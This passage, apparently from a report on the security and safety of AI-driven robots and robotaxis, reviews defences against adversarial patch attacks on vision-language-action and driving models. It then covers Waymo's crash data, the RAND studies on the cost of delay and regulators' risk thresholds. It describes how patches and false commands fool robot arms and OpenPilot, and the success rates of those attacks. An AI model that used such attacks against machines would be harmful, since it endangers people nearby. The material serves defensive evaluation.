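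Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to robots in *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*. They gave clean images to an unmodified copy of the robot's model, and retrained a second copy to focus on the same parts of the image even when a patch was in view. With a printed patch present, a real arm's success rate rose from 23% to 65%, so it still failed in about a third of its attempts. The retrained model ran as fast as the original.

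Retraining can also introduce new errors. In a comparison of attacks on driving software, Chen and colleagues retrained OpenPilot's distance model on a mixture of four attacks. Within 20 metres, the average error under the strongest attack fell from 34 metres to 6. But random noise, which had barely affected the original model at long range, made the retrained model underestimate the distance to cars 60 to 80 metres away by an average of 43 metres. The other long-range errors were small, so this may be a fluke, but a car with that fault could brake for no reason. To find it, a builder would have to retest the model at every distance.

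Resistance to one attack doesn't always carry over to another. After training on sticker attacks alone, a stop-sign detector found 60% of signs under a different attack, compared with 61% before the training.

Another option is to clean each image before the model processes it. Chen and colleagues used an image generator to repair attacked pictures, which cut the 34-metre error to 5 metres but took one to two seconds per image. At 30 mph, a car travels 13 to 27 metres in that time. Faster filters, such as compression and blurring, are less effective. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, attacks on robot models still succeeded roughly 70% to 90% of the time despite these filters.

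### Certified defences

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no attack of a stated kind can change the model's answer. The proof covers patterns nobody has invented yet, which retraining can't do.

*(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a defense in which a model classifies an image many times, each time using one vertical strip with the rest blanked out. The most common classification becomes the final answer. A patch can affect only the classifications of strips it touches. If the patch is $m$ pixels wide, each strip is $s$ pixels wide, and one strip starts at every pixel column, the patch touches at most $m+s-1$ strips.

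Take an image 100 pixels wide, with 100 overlapping strips of 4 pixels each. A patch 9 pixels wide can touch at most $9+4-1=12$ of them. Suppose that 70 strips vote for "stop sign" and 30 for "speed limit". At worst, the attacker moves 12 votes from one side to the other:

$$70-12=58,\qquad 30+12=42.$$

"Stop sign" still wins. Each changed vote narrows the gap by two, so an attacker who can change 12 votes cannot alter the result if the gap exceeds $2\times 12=24$. Here the gap is 40. If the vote were 60 to 40, the gap would be only 20, and the attacker could change the count to 48 to 52.

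The proof depends on the assumed size of the patch. A larger sticker that touches 40 strips could turn the vote into 30 to 70, and the wrong answer would then lead by 40 and pass the same check. The proof also doesn't cover several patches at once, light projected over the whole sign, or the sign's removal, and it doesn't show that the original answer was right. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that certificates in general have this last limit, because a stable answer can be wrong and the image may already have been attacked. They also worry that operators who hear the word "guarantee" will see no need for other protection.

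Traffic signs are especially hard to certify against adversarial patches because the part that matters is small. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that covers parts of the image with one or two black squares, chosen from a set of 36. If the model reads the sign correctly under all 666 combinations, no single patch that fits under a square can change the result. With ordinary training, only 4.8% of test images passed, since one square can hide the digits that distinguish a 30 limit from an 80. Training on covered signs raised the share to 60%.

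The guarantee covers one square patch that takes up 2.4% of the image. If a sign 75 centimetres wide fills the image, that patch is the size of a sticker about 12 centimetres across. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems (2025)* found that the share of images certified by a similar masking method fell significantly as the patch grew. Each image also needs up to 666 runs of the model, which is a lot of computation for a moving car.

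A larger drawback is that the defence causes more errors when nobody is attacking. The ordinary model misread 0.8% of clean signs, while the model retrained with the defence misread 6.3%. On signs with patches, the defence cut the error rate from 23.4% to 14.3%. It therefore reduces total errors only if more than about 38% of signs carry a patch, and no city has patches on that many of its signs. The total isn't the only consideration, though, because errors caused by an attacker may be more dangerous than ordinary ones.

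A robot's model outputs a movement rather than a label, and two good movements are seldom identical. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) therefore covers part of the image, computes a movement, and checks that it stays nearly the same when any second part is also covered. One of the second covers must hide the attacker's patch, so a movement that passes is close to one computed with the patch hidden.

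A real arm succeeded in nine of ten trials without a patch, four of ten with one, and six of ten with a patch and the defence. Only three of those six successes were certified from start to finish, and the difference between four and six could easily be luck. In simulation, certified success against patches averaged between 62% and 94%, depending on the model. But the certificate covers whether the movements are consistent, not whether they are safe, and Lu and colleagues calibrated the check so that it could reject up to half of all unattacked runs. When no movement passes, the arm still moves without a certificate, so a builder would have to decide whether it should stop instead.

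### Cross-checking the sensors

An adversarial patch can change what a robot's camera appears to show without changing the readings from its joint sensors. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Li and Xu, 2026) uses this to detect attacks. The defense calculates from the joint sensors where the arm should appear in the image, then compares that with where the model's visual features place it. If the two disagree, the software makes the model ignore the suspicious part of the image.

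A real robot arm picked up a toy duck and put it in a bowl in 19 of 20 trials without a patch, and in 5 of 20 with one. With the defence, it succeeded in 16 of 20 trials with a patch, and the software detected the patch in all 20. The team also simulated patches designed to evade the detector, and those that evaded it did little more damage than random noise. This is better evidence than most defences have, although it covers only one family of attack. The method won't detect a patch that makes the model mistake a knife for a spoon while leaving its view of the arm intact, and it needs joint readings that an intruder hasn't falsified.

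Cars can compare cameras with radar and lidar, but the builder must choose what to do when they disagree. Suppose that an attack fools the camera half the time and the radar one time in ten, independently:

| Braking rule | Real obstacle missed | False obstacle accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Brake if either sensor detects an obstacle | 5% | 55% |
| Brake only if both detect it | 55% | 5% |

A car with two sensors can brake when either one detects an obstacle, or only when both do. An attacker can exploit the first rule by making one sensor detect an obstacle that isn't there, and the second by hiding a real obstacle from one sensor. The first rule suits a street full of pedestrians, but false stops are more dangerous on a motorway. Adding a third sensor and following the majority helps, unless one attack can fool two sensors at once, as some specially shaped objects can.

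Merging the sensors' data inside a trained model protects less than comparing the sensors' readings in a separate step. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri warn in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* that such fusion can even amplify an attack, and Li and colleagues list its fragility among the field's overlooked problems.

### Limits on speed, force and distance

A controller separate from the AI model blocks any command that would move the machine too fast, too forcefully or too close to a person. It doesn't need to detect an attack, because it applies the same limits to every command.

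Limits on distance, speed and motor force work together. Suppose a person walks towards a robot arm at 1.6 metres per second while the arm moves towards them at 1 metre per second. If the arm takes half a second to detect the person and stop, the gap between them could shrink by $0.5\times(1.6+1)=1.3$ metres, so the controller must begin the stop while they are at least that far apart. A lower speed limit shortens this distance, and a limit on motor force reduces the injury if the distance measurement is wrong.

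The best evidence for cars comes from the 2025 simulation of OpenPilot's safeguards by Chen and colleagues, in which every attacked run without safeguards ended in an accident. They ran 120 attacks each on the distance to the car ahead, on the steering and on both together. These are the shares of accidents that each safeguard prevented:

| Safeguard | False distance | False steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
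| Driver who reacts in 2.5 seconds | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| Emergency braking on falsified data | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| Emergency braking with its own sensor | 100% | 41% | 42% |
| Driver, command limits and braking with its own sensor | 100% | 53% | 52% |

Even with its own sensor, emergency braking prevented fewer than half of the accidents that involved false steering. It prevented those only because the car was also speeding towards the vehicle ahead, which triggered the brakes before the car left the lane. A builder who relies on emergency braking still needs a separate check on steering.

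Adding safeguards can make things worse. When an attack falsified both distance and steering, the driver alone prevented 69% of accidents, but the driver and the other safeguards together prevented only about half. The emergency brake overrode the driver, who might otherwise have steered back into the lane. Chen and colleagues also tried a trained backup model with clean sensor data. It avoided nearly all the forward collisions caused by a false distance, but drove out of its lane or into a vehicle alongside in 66% of runs.

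Driver reaction mattered most for steering. A driver who reacted in one second prevented 78% of steering accidents, compared with 40% for one who took 3.5 seconds. A driverless car has no driver to react, so its builder can't count on this protection. The study was done entirely in simulation and used a simple model of how people react, so its ranking of the safeguards is more useful than the exact percentages.

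A limit on commands can also make a machine less safe. OpenPilot's command check limits braking to 3.5 metres per second squared, which reduces the danger from a false command to brake hard. But at that rate, a car needs 71 metres to stop from 50 mph, compared with 42 metres at 6 metres per second squared. The emergency brake must therefore be able to exceed the limit, and the builder has to protect it from the same attacker. Chen and colleagues note that some cars switch off emergency braking when driver assistance is active, so a reviewer should check that it stays on.

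Sinha and colleagues find that physical limits give strong assurance against collisions but miss hazards that depend on context. For example, a cleaning robot can mix bleach with ammonia without exceeding any speed or force limit. Catching this hazard requires a check of the robot's plan, such as PROTEA, which also makes errors.

### Authenticated commands and updates

Limits on movement don't stop an intruder from sending false commands that fall within them. To guard against this, the legitimate sender can attach a short code to each message, computed from its contents, a counter and a secret key. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ. The counter lets the receiver reject a genuine "release brakes" message that an attacker has recorded and replayed.

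Authenticating messages takes space and time. A standard CAN message carries at most eight bytes of data, so the builder must use a short authentication code, split messages up or install a newer network. Each machine also needs its own key. In the robot vacuum case, anyone with one machine's certificate could command others, so authenticating with it gave almost no protection.

The manufacturer signs each software update with a private key, and the machine checks the signature with a public key. The machine stores only the public key, so someone who takes it apart finds nothing they can use to sign their own software. The machine should also reject old versions, because an old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature.

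A signature does not protect against the supplier, as with the Oslo buses, or against an intruder who controls a computer that holds the key. Road workers' detour signs also carry no signature for a car to check. Burbano and colleagues conclude that authenticating outside instructions works only in highly constrained settings. In other settings, they argue, the machine must judge whether an instruction is appropriate to the situation. Nobody has yet shown that a model can do this reliably under attack.

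### Dividing the fleet

The builder can limit how many machines an intruder reaches by dividing them into groups, each with its own keys, servers and administrator accounts. If the groups share an administrator's password, an intruder who steals it can get into all of them.

The operator could also spread each group thinly across the city, which would leave more gaps to drive through if its cars stalled. Stalled cars block a road when several stop close together, so a group containing every car in one district could close that district if it stalled.

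Operators should also release updates to a small part of the fleet at a time, so that a malicious update reaches fewer machines before someone notices it. If an operator with 1,000 cars updates 2% of them a day and notices a malicious update after three days, only 60 cars will have received it. But at that pace a genuine security fix would take 50 days to reach the whole fleet, and attackers could use the flaw in the meantime. A faster route for urgent fixes would solve that problem, but an intruder could use it too by labeling a malicious update urgent. Slow release also fails if the malicious software behaves normally until every car has it.

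Dividing the machines into separate groups forces an attacker to break in several times, which gives the operator a chance to notice, though it doesn't remove a flaw that all the machines share.

### When stopping is dangerous

Many of these measures end in the same way: something looks wrong, so the machine enters its safe fallback state. Whether that is safe depends on where it happens. Let $p$ be the chance that continuing causes a crash, $h_c$ the harm from that crash and $h_s$ the expected harm from stopping. Stopping is better only if

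$$p\,h_c>h_s .$$

In an empty car park, $h_s$ is close to zero, so the car should stop at the slightest doubt. If a sudden stop on a motorway has a 2% chance of causing a fatal crash, the car should stop only if continuing is more dangerous than that. It may do better to slow down gradually and leave at the next exit, using whichever sensors still agree.

A drone has no neutral state. If its motors stop at a height of 50 metres, it reaches the ground at up to 70 mph. Hovering uses up the battery, and flying home depends on a position signal that the attacker may have falsified. A surgical robot might leave an instrument pressed against moving tissue if it freezes, or release a clamped blood vessel if it lets go, so its fallback has to include a surgeon who is ready to take over.

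An attacker may want the machine to stop, as in the case of the activists with traffic cones, a kidnapper or the arm-freezing patch in *Hidden in Plain Sight*. A detector can make such an attack easier if the machine stops at every alarm. The joint-sensor check detected the patch in all 20 trials, so stopping at each alarm would have halted the arm every time, as the attacker wanted. Instead, the arm ignored the patch and finished the task in 16 trials. Continuing can also be dangerous, because in the other four trials the arm kept moving and failed.

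The builder should treat the fallback as another function that an attacker can target, and rate the severity and feasibility of attacks on it. For a car, this means testing whether it can still leave the traffic lane when its camera is blinded, its position data is false or it has lost contact with its server. The builder should also estimate how many cars a single alarm could stop at once.

### Recording the residual risk

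After all this work, the builder has to tell the decision-maker what remains. A single word such as "low" isn't enough, because it doesn't show whether the attack is hard, the harm is small or nobody tested it. Here is what an entry might look like for an imaginary robotaxi, with invented test results:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attack and attacker | A prankster copies a published sticker that hides a stop sign |
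| Machine and operating domain | Software version 4.2, residential streets, up to 25 mph |
| Severity | S0 in the typical case, S3 in a reasonable worst case |
| Reach | Any car that passes the sign until someone removes the sticker |
| Feasibility | High for a person who copies the sticker |
| Measures | Stored map of stop signs; emergency brake with its own radar |
| Evidence | The car stopped in all 300 track runs with the sticker, in daylight |
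| Not covered | Signs missing from the map; rain; a sticker redesigned for this car |
| Fallback and its danger | Slows to 10 mph if map and camera disagree; a following car may hit it |
| Remaining risk | Failure on fewer than about 1% of approaches in the tested conditions; severity still S3 |
| Review | After a software change, a new published attack or any incident |
| Accepted by | Name, role and date |

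The entry lists severity separately from the attack's chance of success because different measures affect each one. The map makes the attack less likely to work but wouldn't make a collision less severe. A lower speed limit would reduce the severity.

A builder should multiply the failure rates of two safety measures only if their failures are independent. If a map error leaves one stop sign in 100 unprotected and the emergency brake fails one time in ten, independent failures would coincide one time in 1,000. But an intruder who controls the computer that runs both measures could disable them together.

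The list also needs entries for attacks that nobody has tested, marked "unknown". If the builder leaves them out, the decision-maker may take a short list as a sign that the machine is safe.

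## Measuring the benefits and the cost of delay

The decision to deploy a machine depends on how much harm it prevents, as well as on its residual risks. There is now a lot of evidence on how much harm driverless cars prevent, although most of it comes from one company.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes a running comparison of its driverless cars with human drivers. By the end of June 2026 the cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo uses the human crash rate in those areas to estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. Its own count includes every crash in which one of its cars hit something or was hit, regardless of who was at fault or who was hurt, unless the car was parked in a valid space.

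| Crash outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

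The first three pairs of counts follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals are approximate and treat the human rate as exact. A fleet with three serious crashes could plausibly average anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 over the same distance in the long run. Compared with the 58 expected at the human rate, that is a reduction of between 85% and 99%, which is a large benefit even at the low end.

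The cars avoid some kinds of crash much better than others. Injury crashes at junctions fell by 96%, but rear-end crashes fell by only 48% and made up nearly half of the 183. Waymo's car is usually the one hit from behind, and an attack that makes it brake for no reason would cause more of these crashes.

### How Waymo built the human benchmark

The human figures come from police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because busy streets have more crashes. It also raises the human injury figure because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The serious-injury figure has no such correction.

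The percentages for single cities need more caution. Waymo's injury crash rates were similar in Phoenix and San Francisco, at 0.56 and 0.67 per million miles. The human benchmarks were 1.95 and 6.71, so the reduction was 71% in Phoenix and 90% in San Francisco. Most of that gap comes from the human figures, which depend on how people drive in each city and how thoroughly the police record crashes.

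Two peer-reviewed papers, both led by Waymo's Kusano, set out the method. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the first covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. The second covered 56.7 million miles and split the crashes into 11 types. Waymo reports 92% fewer injury crashes for pedestrians and 82% fewer each for cyclists and motorcyclists. The overall injury reduction has hardly changed since the first paper, which is reassuring, although each new total includes the earlier miles.

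Pooling all those miles can hide a bad software version. The fleet now drives about 17 million miles a month. If an update doubled the injury crash rate for a month, it would cause about 11 extra injury crashes, but the overall reduction would fall only from 82% to 81%. Waymo relies on separate checks before release to catch such a version. A regulator would have to ask for figures by version, which would have wide error margins over short periods.

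### Checks by people outside the company

The most useful independent study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger took the crash reports that driverless-car companies had to file with the federal regulator between 2021 and 2024, and removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes on public roads. They read the remaining 736 descriptions and judged that a reasonable person would have called the police in only 22% of cases.

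Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of those crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower, and its injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure. The comparison probably understates Waymo's advantage slightly, because the human count includes only reported crashes, and about half of all crashes go unreported.

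The two sets of results disagree on individual cities. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco, where Waymo reports its largest reduction in injury crashes among the three biggest cities. In Austin, the crash rate was 4% higher than for humans, though the sample was small. The studies count different outcomes, and Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco result may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as police-reportable. Neither San Francisco figure should carry much weight alone.

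IIHS did its own analysis but depended on Waymo for the data. Companies must report crashes but not mileage. Waymo discloses its mileage voluntarily, but its competitors don't, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Waymo's record can't be used to estimate them either. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), an early comparison in San Francisco, found a higher crash rate for Cruise's driverless cars than for Waymo's.

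Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't rely on police records. Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, worked with Waymo to count liability claims, which other people make when they hold the car's operator responsible. Over the first 3.8 million miles, property claims were 76% lower than for human drivers and there were no injury claims. A later study covered 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives its results as 88% fewer property claims and 92% fewer injury claims. The reductions were 86% and 90% when compared with only the newest human-driven cars, which have modern driver assistance, so better vehicles explain very little of Waymo's advantage. Liability claims leave out most crashes that were someone else's fault. Waymo's staff also co-wrote the first study, so the claims add a different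 kind of data but not a fully independent assessment.

### Objections to the comparison

Some critics think the human benchmark is too easy to beat because the average includes drivers who are drunk, asleep or on the phone. Waymo answers that nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. RAND, an American policy research institute, put the share of US fatal crashes involving alcohol at 41% in 2016. As a rough correction, removing the same share of the 58 expected serious crashes would leave 34, and Waymo's three would still be 91% fewer.

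The choice of roads is a more serious limit. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes, and Waymo didn't offer driverless freeway trips during the IIHS study. Waymo's own comparison also leaves out freeways. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars use only city roads the company has already mapped. The five areas also get no significant snow. These limits don't undermine the results for mapped city streets, but decision-makers elsewhere have to treat the benefit as a forecast.

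Robotaxis also drive empty between passengers, so there are fewer people inside to hurt. Waymo points out that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is on board, and that its rate of airbag crashes is 82% below that of human drivers, the same reduction as for injuries. This is good evidence that empty seats don't explain the result, but it doesn't show whether the empty miles are justified. At 18% of the human injury rate, the service reduces total injuries only if more than 18% of its miles, including the empty ones, replace average human driving. The share should be well above 18% if riders would otherwise have driven, but could be lower if most would have taken a train.

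All of these figures also come from ordinary traffic, in which attacks were rare.

### Why deaths are harder to measure

Road deaths are much rarer than injuries. In 2013, the United States had 77 reported injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. At that rate, about three people would have died if humans had driven Waymo's 271.3 million miles. A fleet with the same death rate would still have a 5% chance of recording no deaths over that distance.

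In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, turned this problem into a distance. Their formula is the exact form of the rule of three, solved for the number of trials, which here are miles. To claim with confidence $C$ that its death rate per mile is no higher than $F$, a fleet must drive $n$ miles without a death:

$$n=\frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-F)}.$$

Autonomous cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence ($C = 0.95$) that their fatality rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles ($F = 1.09\times10^{-8}$ per mile). That looked impractical in 2016, since 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would have needed 12.5 years.

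To show that the cars are safer than people takes much longer than to show that they are no worse, because the test then has to detect a difference between two small numbers. These are some of RAND's results, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists:

| What the miles must show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for humans, with none during the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
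| Rate 20% lower than for humans | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

Waymo would need more than 50 years to drive 11 billion miles at 4 million miles a week. For a car that causes half as many deaths, RAND's formula gives only about 1.1 billion miles, which would take a little over five years at the same pace.

Waymo's mileage probably passed 275 million in July 2026 and, at that pace, would have reached about 360 million by early December. But RAND's smaller figure assumes no deaths. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately from serious injuries, and at least one person has died in a crash involving one of its cars. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. The Waymo wasn't at fault, but the human death rate also includes deaths that a driver in the crash couldn't have prevented. With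 one death, the same test requires about 435 million miles, and with two, about 578 million.

The benchmark is also questionable. The US death rate had risen to about 1.34 per 100 million miles by 2022, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At that rate, the 275 million miles would fall to 224 million. Both rates cover the whole country, including freeways and motorcycles. They also count each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash. A company that counts every fatal crash its cars are in counts the full death even when another vehicle was involved, which makes the test stricter for a robotaxi fleet.

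Waymo has tried to use simulation to estimate the effect on deaths without waiting for enough real-world data. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo chose the method and ran the simulations itself, so this is supporting evidence at best. The fall in serious injuries is a better reason to expect fewer deaths, though nobody has yet measured a fall in deaths directly.

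### The Enemy of Good

If proof takes that long, more people will die in crashes during the wait. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and her RAND colleague David Groves tried to estimate how many. They compared a policy that allows driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until the cars are 75% or 90% safer.

Their model adds up road deaths year by year. In simplified form,

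$$D(t)=M(t)\,\big[(1-s(t))\,h(t)+s(t)\,a(t)\big],$$

where $M$ is the total distance people travel, $s$ is the share of it in driverless cars, and $h$ and $a$ are the death rates per mile of human-driven and driverless cars. The user supplies guesses about how each of these will change. Kalra and Groves ran 500 combinations.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two scenarios. In the first, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020. They become about 90% safer by 2035, take 40 years to account for 80% of all miles driven, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. The cars then reach 80% of miles in 30 years, but they save 580,000 lives by 2070, about 520,000 fewer than in the first scenario.

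In most of the 500 futures, introducing the cars early saved more lives in the short term than waiting. In the long term, waiting at best saved about as many lives as early introduction. This happened when the cars improved quickly without being in wide use, which Kalra and Groves thought implausible.

The early cars contribute very little to this result. If 37,000 people die on the roads each year, cars that are 10% safer and cover 5% of the miles save about 185 lives a year, while cars that are 90% safer and cover 80% of the miles save more than 26,000. Nearly all the lives saved in the first scenario therefore come from getting safer, more widely used cars sooner. This assumes that cars improve mainly by driving among the public, and that people come to trust them by seeing them there.

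Waymo's record gives some reason to doubt RAND's assumption about how self-driving cars improve. Waymo's cars already had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over their first 7.1 million miles, when the fleet was tiny. Test drivers, simulation and a few small services seem to have produced much of the improvement that RAND expected from mass use. This weakens the case for releasing a car that is barely better than a human, but it doesn't support holding back one that is already far better.

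A smaller concern is that Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company, and had worked on Google's driverless-car project. RAND disclosed this and said that neither he nor the companies influenced the work. The formula is simple enough for sceptics to try their own numbers.

### Attacks and backlash in the model

RAND's model leaves out attacks. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) lists the inputs as growth in travel, the safety of ordinary cars, the spread of driverless ones, their effect on demand, their safety over time, and whether owners can upgrade them. RAND's article about the two scenarios mentions cybersecurity only as one of the issues that will affect when the cars reach the market. But a year earlier, Kalra and Paddock had named crashes caused by cyberattacks as a possible new risk. A user could add an average yearly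 number of deaths from attacks to the death rate $a(t)$, but a smooth rate doesn't describe fleet-wide attacks well, because they might cause no deaths for 20 years and then hundreds in an afternoon. The model also doesn't account for defences that might improve during a delay.

Kalra herself raised the best-known objection to her result when she warned that a crash involving even a relatively safe car could set off a backlash that halts the industry, with "potentially the greatest loss of life over time". She thought the right threshold for deployment was probably somewhere between barely better than average and nearly perfect.

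The two scenarios give an idea of how likely a backlash would have to be. Suppose that early introduction carries a probability $p$ of a disaster that ends driverless cars for good before they have saved anyone, and that late introduction carries no such risk. Early introduction still saves more lives on average if

$$(1-p)\times 1{,}100{,}000 > 580{,}000,$$

which holds for any $p$ below about 47%. A temporary ban would do less damage and leave even more room. On these numbers, fear of a backlash justifies precautions against a disaster more than it justifies a 20-year wait. The answer could change if early cars were much easier to attack than later ones, because then a delay would also reduce the harm from the disaster itself.

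People may also deny that only the total matters. Christopher Morrison, a biostatistician at the University of Pennsylvania, told HealthDay (2017) that the decision would also depend on how much people tolerate machine errors compared with human errors. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, the association of US state road-safety offices, objects to that difference in tolerance. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he says people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting human drivers' record. Some groups could also be worse off even if the total falls. Waymo's figures show no sign of this for pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, but they don't separate children or wheelchair users from other pedestrians.

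### What a delay would cost now

For a fleet that already exists, the harm from a delay can be estimated from current crash data, without projecting to 2070. Waymo's figures imply about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than with human drivers, including 0.2 fewer serious ones. At 4 million miles a week, taking the whole fleet off the road for six months would mean about 320 more injury crashes, 21 of them serious. Waymo similarly estimates that its fleet prevents one serious crash every eight days.

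That estimate assumes that, without the fleet, average human drivers would cover the same distance. The true number is lower because the fleet's cars drive some of those miles empty and some riders would take a bus instead. If only half of the miles replaced human driving, human drivers would be expected to have 512 injury crashes, compared with the fleet's 183, and six months without the fleet would result in about 126 additional injury crashes instead of 320.

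The harm from a delay also depends on how much of the service it stops. On the more generous assumption, keeping the cars out of one new city for a year, at a million miles a month, would mean roughly 37 more injury crashes. A decision-maker can compare that number with what the delay is meant to achieve, such as testing the fallback or fixing a known flaw.

### Other machines

Automatic emergency braking has a longer record than driverless cars, but it does much less. Waymo, which has an interest in the comparison because it makes driverless cars, says the braking halves crashes in which the equipped car hits the one ahead, and that these are about a quarter of all crashes. By those figures, it would prevent roughly one crash in eight. A human still drives, so if the system fails, the driver is usually no worse off than without it.

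Automated insulin delivery has evidence from a randomized trial, which no robotaxi company has. The system reads a glucose sensor and automatically adjusts an insulin pump every few minutes. In a 2019 trial in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Brown and colleagues randomly assigned 168 people with type 1 diabetes to such a system or to a pump and sensor without automatic control. Over six months, the share of time that the first group's blood sugar was in the target range rose from 61% to 71%, while the second group's stayed at 59%. Because assignment was random, differences between the patients can't easily explain the result, whereas Waymo has to adjust for differences in streets and districts. Like the robotaxi data, the trial was too small and too short to show whether fewer people die. The control software is also much simpler than a driving model.

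Household humanoids lack evidence of this kind. No maker has published a comparison of injuries in homes with and without its robot. Nobody has counted the hours these robots spend near people, which would be the equivalent of mileage, and there is no agreed human benchmark for chores. Such a robot might prevent falls by climbing ladders so that its owner doesn't have to, or it might only save time, which is a benefit but doesn't offset an injury the way an avoided crash does. Until somebody measures it, the entry for injuries prevented should be "unknown", like the entry for an attack that nobody has tested.

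## Weighing the residual risk against the benefits

A fleet of driverless cars may prevent deaths in ordinary traffic every year and still carry a small chance of an attack that kills many people at once. A decision-maker needs estimates of both and a rule for comparing them. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how a company should show that it is ready to deploy. One rule in use allows an attack risk hundreds of times higher than another does.

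### The rival rules

The simplest rule is to choose the option with the fewest expected deaths, and supporters of robotaxis often argue this way. In *AI vs. Human Drivers* (2025), the security researcher Bruce Schneier quotes a neurosurgeon who wrote in the New York Times that there is a "public health imperative" to expand the use of driverless cars quickly. The neurosurgeon thinks the crash data are like the results of a trial that doctors end early because the treatment works so well that withholding it would be unethical.

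Streetsblog USA's *The False Trolley Problem at the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) compares this reasoning to diverting a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five. It objects to pinning hopes for road safety on driverless cars and putting more than $100 billion into them. David Zipper similarly argued in Bloomberg that cities have cheaper ways to prevent crashes. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* answers that allowing Waymo to operate costs taxpayers nothing and doesn't stop a city from building safer crossings.

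A different rule requires only that the machines be safer than human drivers on balance. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving adopted it in 2017, when it called licensing such systems unjustifiable unless they were expected to cause less harm than human driving. According to Koopman and Widen's *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), the German car industry has since made this "positive risk balance" its main guide. Suppose a fleet kills slightly more people than human drivers this year, but the experience makes later cars much safer. Someone who counts expected deaths over decades might approve that fleet, while the German rule would forbid it. The German rule would also allow a fleet that is only slightly safer than human drivers, even if a cheap change could make it far safer.

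British regulators avoid that last problem by requiring a risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In 2001 the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) set out its approach in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which divides risks into three regions. HSE normally treats an activity's risk as unacceptable, whatever the benefit, if it exposes a member of the public to a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000. It treats a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, people may run the risk for the sake of the benefits, provided that the operator reduces it as far as is reasonably practicable.

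The European Union suggests a fixed ceiling. The 2022 text of its regulation on fully automated vehicles gives an indicative figure of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation. At 25 mph this comes to

$$\frac{10^{-7}}{25}=4\times10^{-9}\ \text{deaths per mile},$$

or 0.4 per 100 million miles, a little over a third of the American rate in 2013. Because the ceiling counts hours, it is stricter per mile for faster vehicles, and at 60 mph it allows only 0.17. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, explains that the figure comes from accident totals for the whole EU and doesn't reflect how well a careful driver performs.

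Some regulators also set a stricter limit on accidents with many deaths. HSE proposes treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

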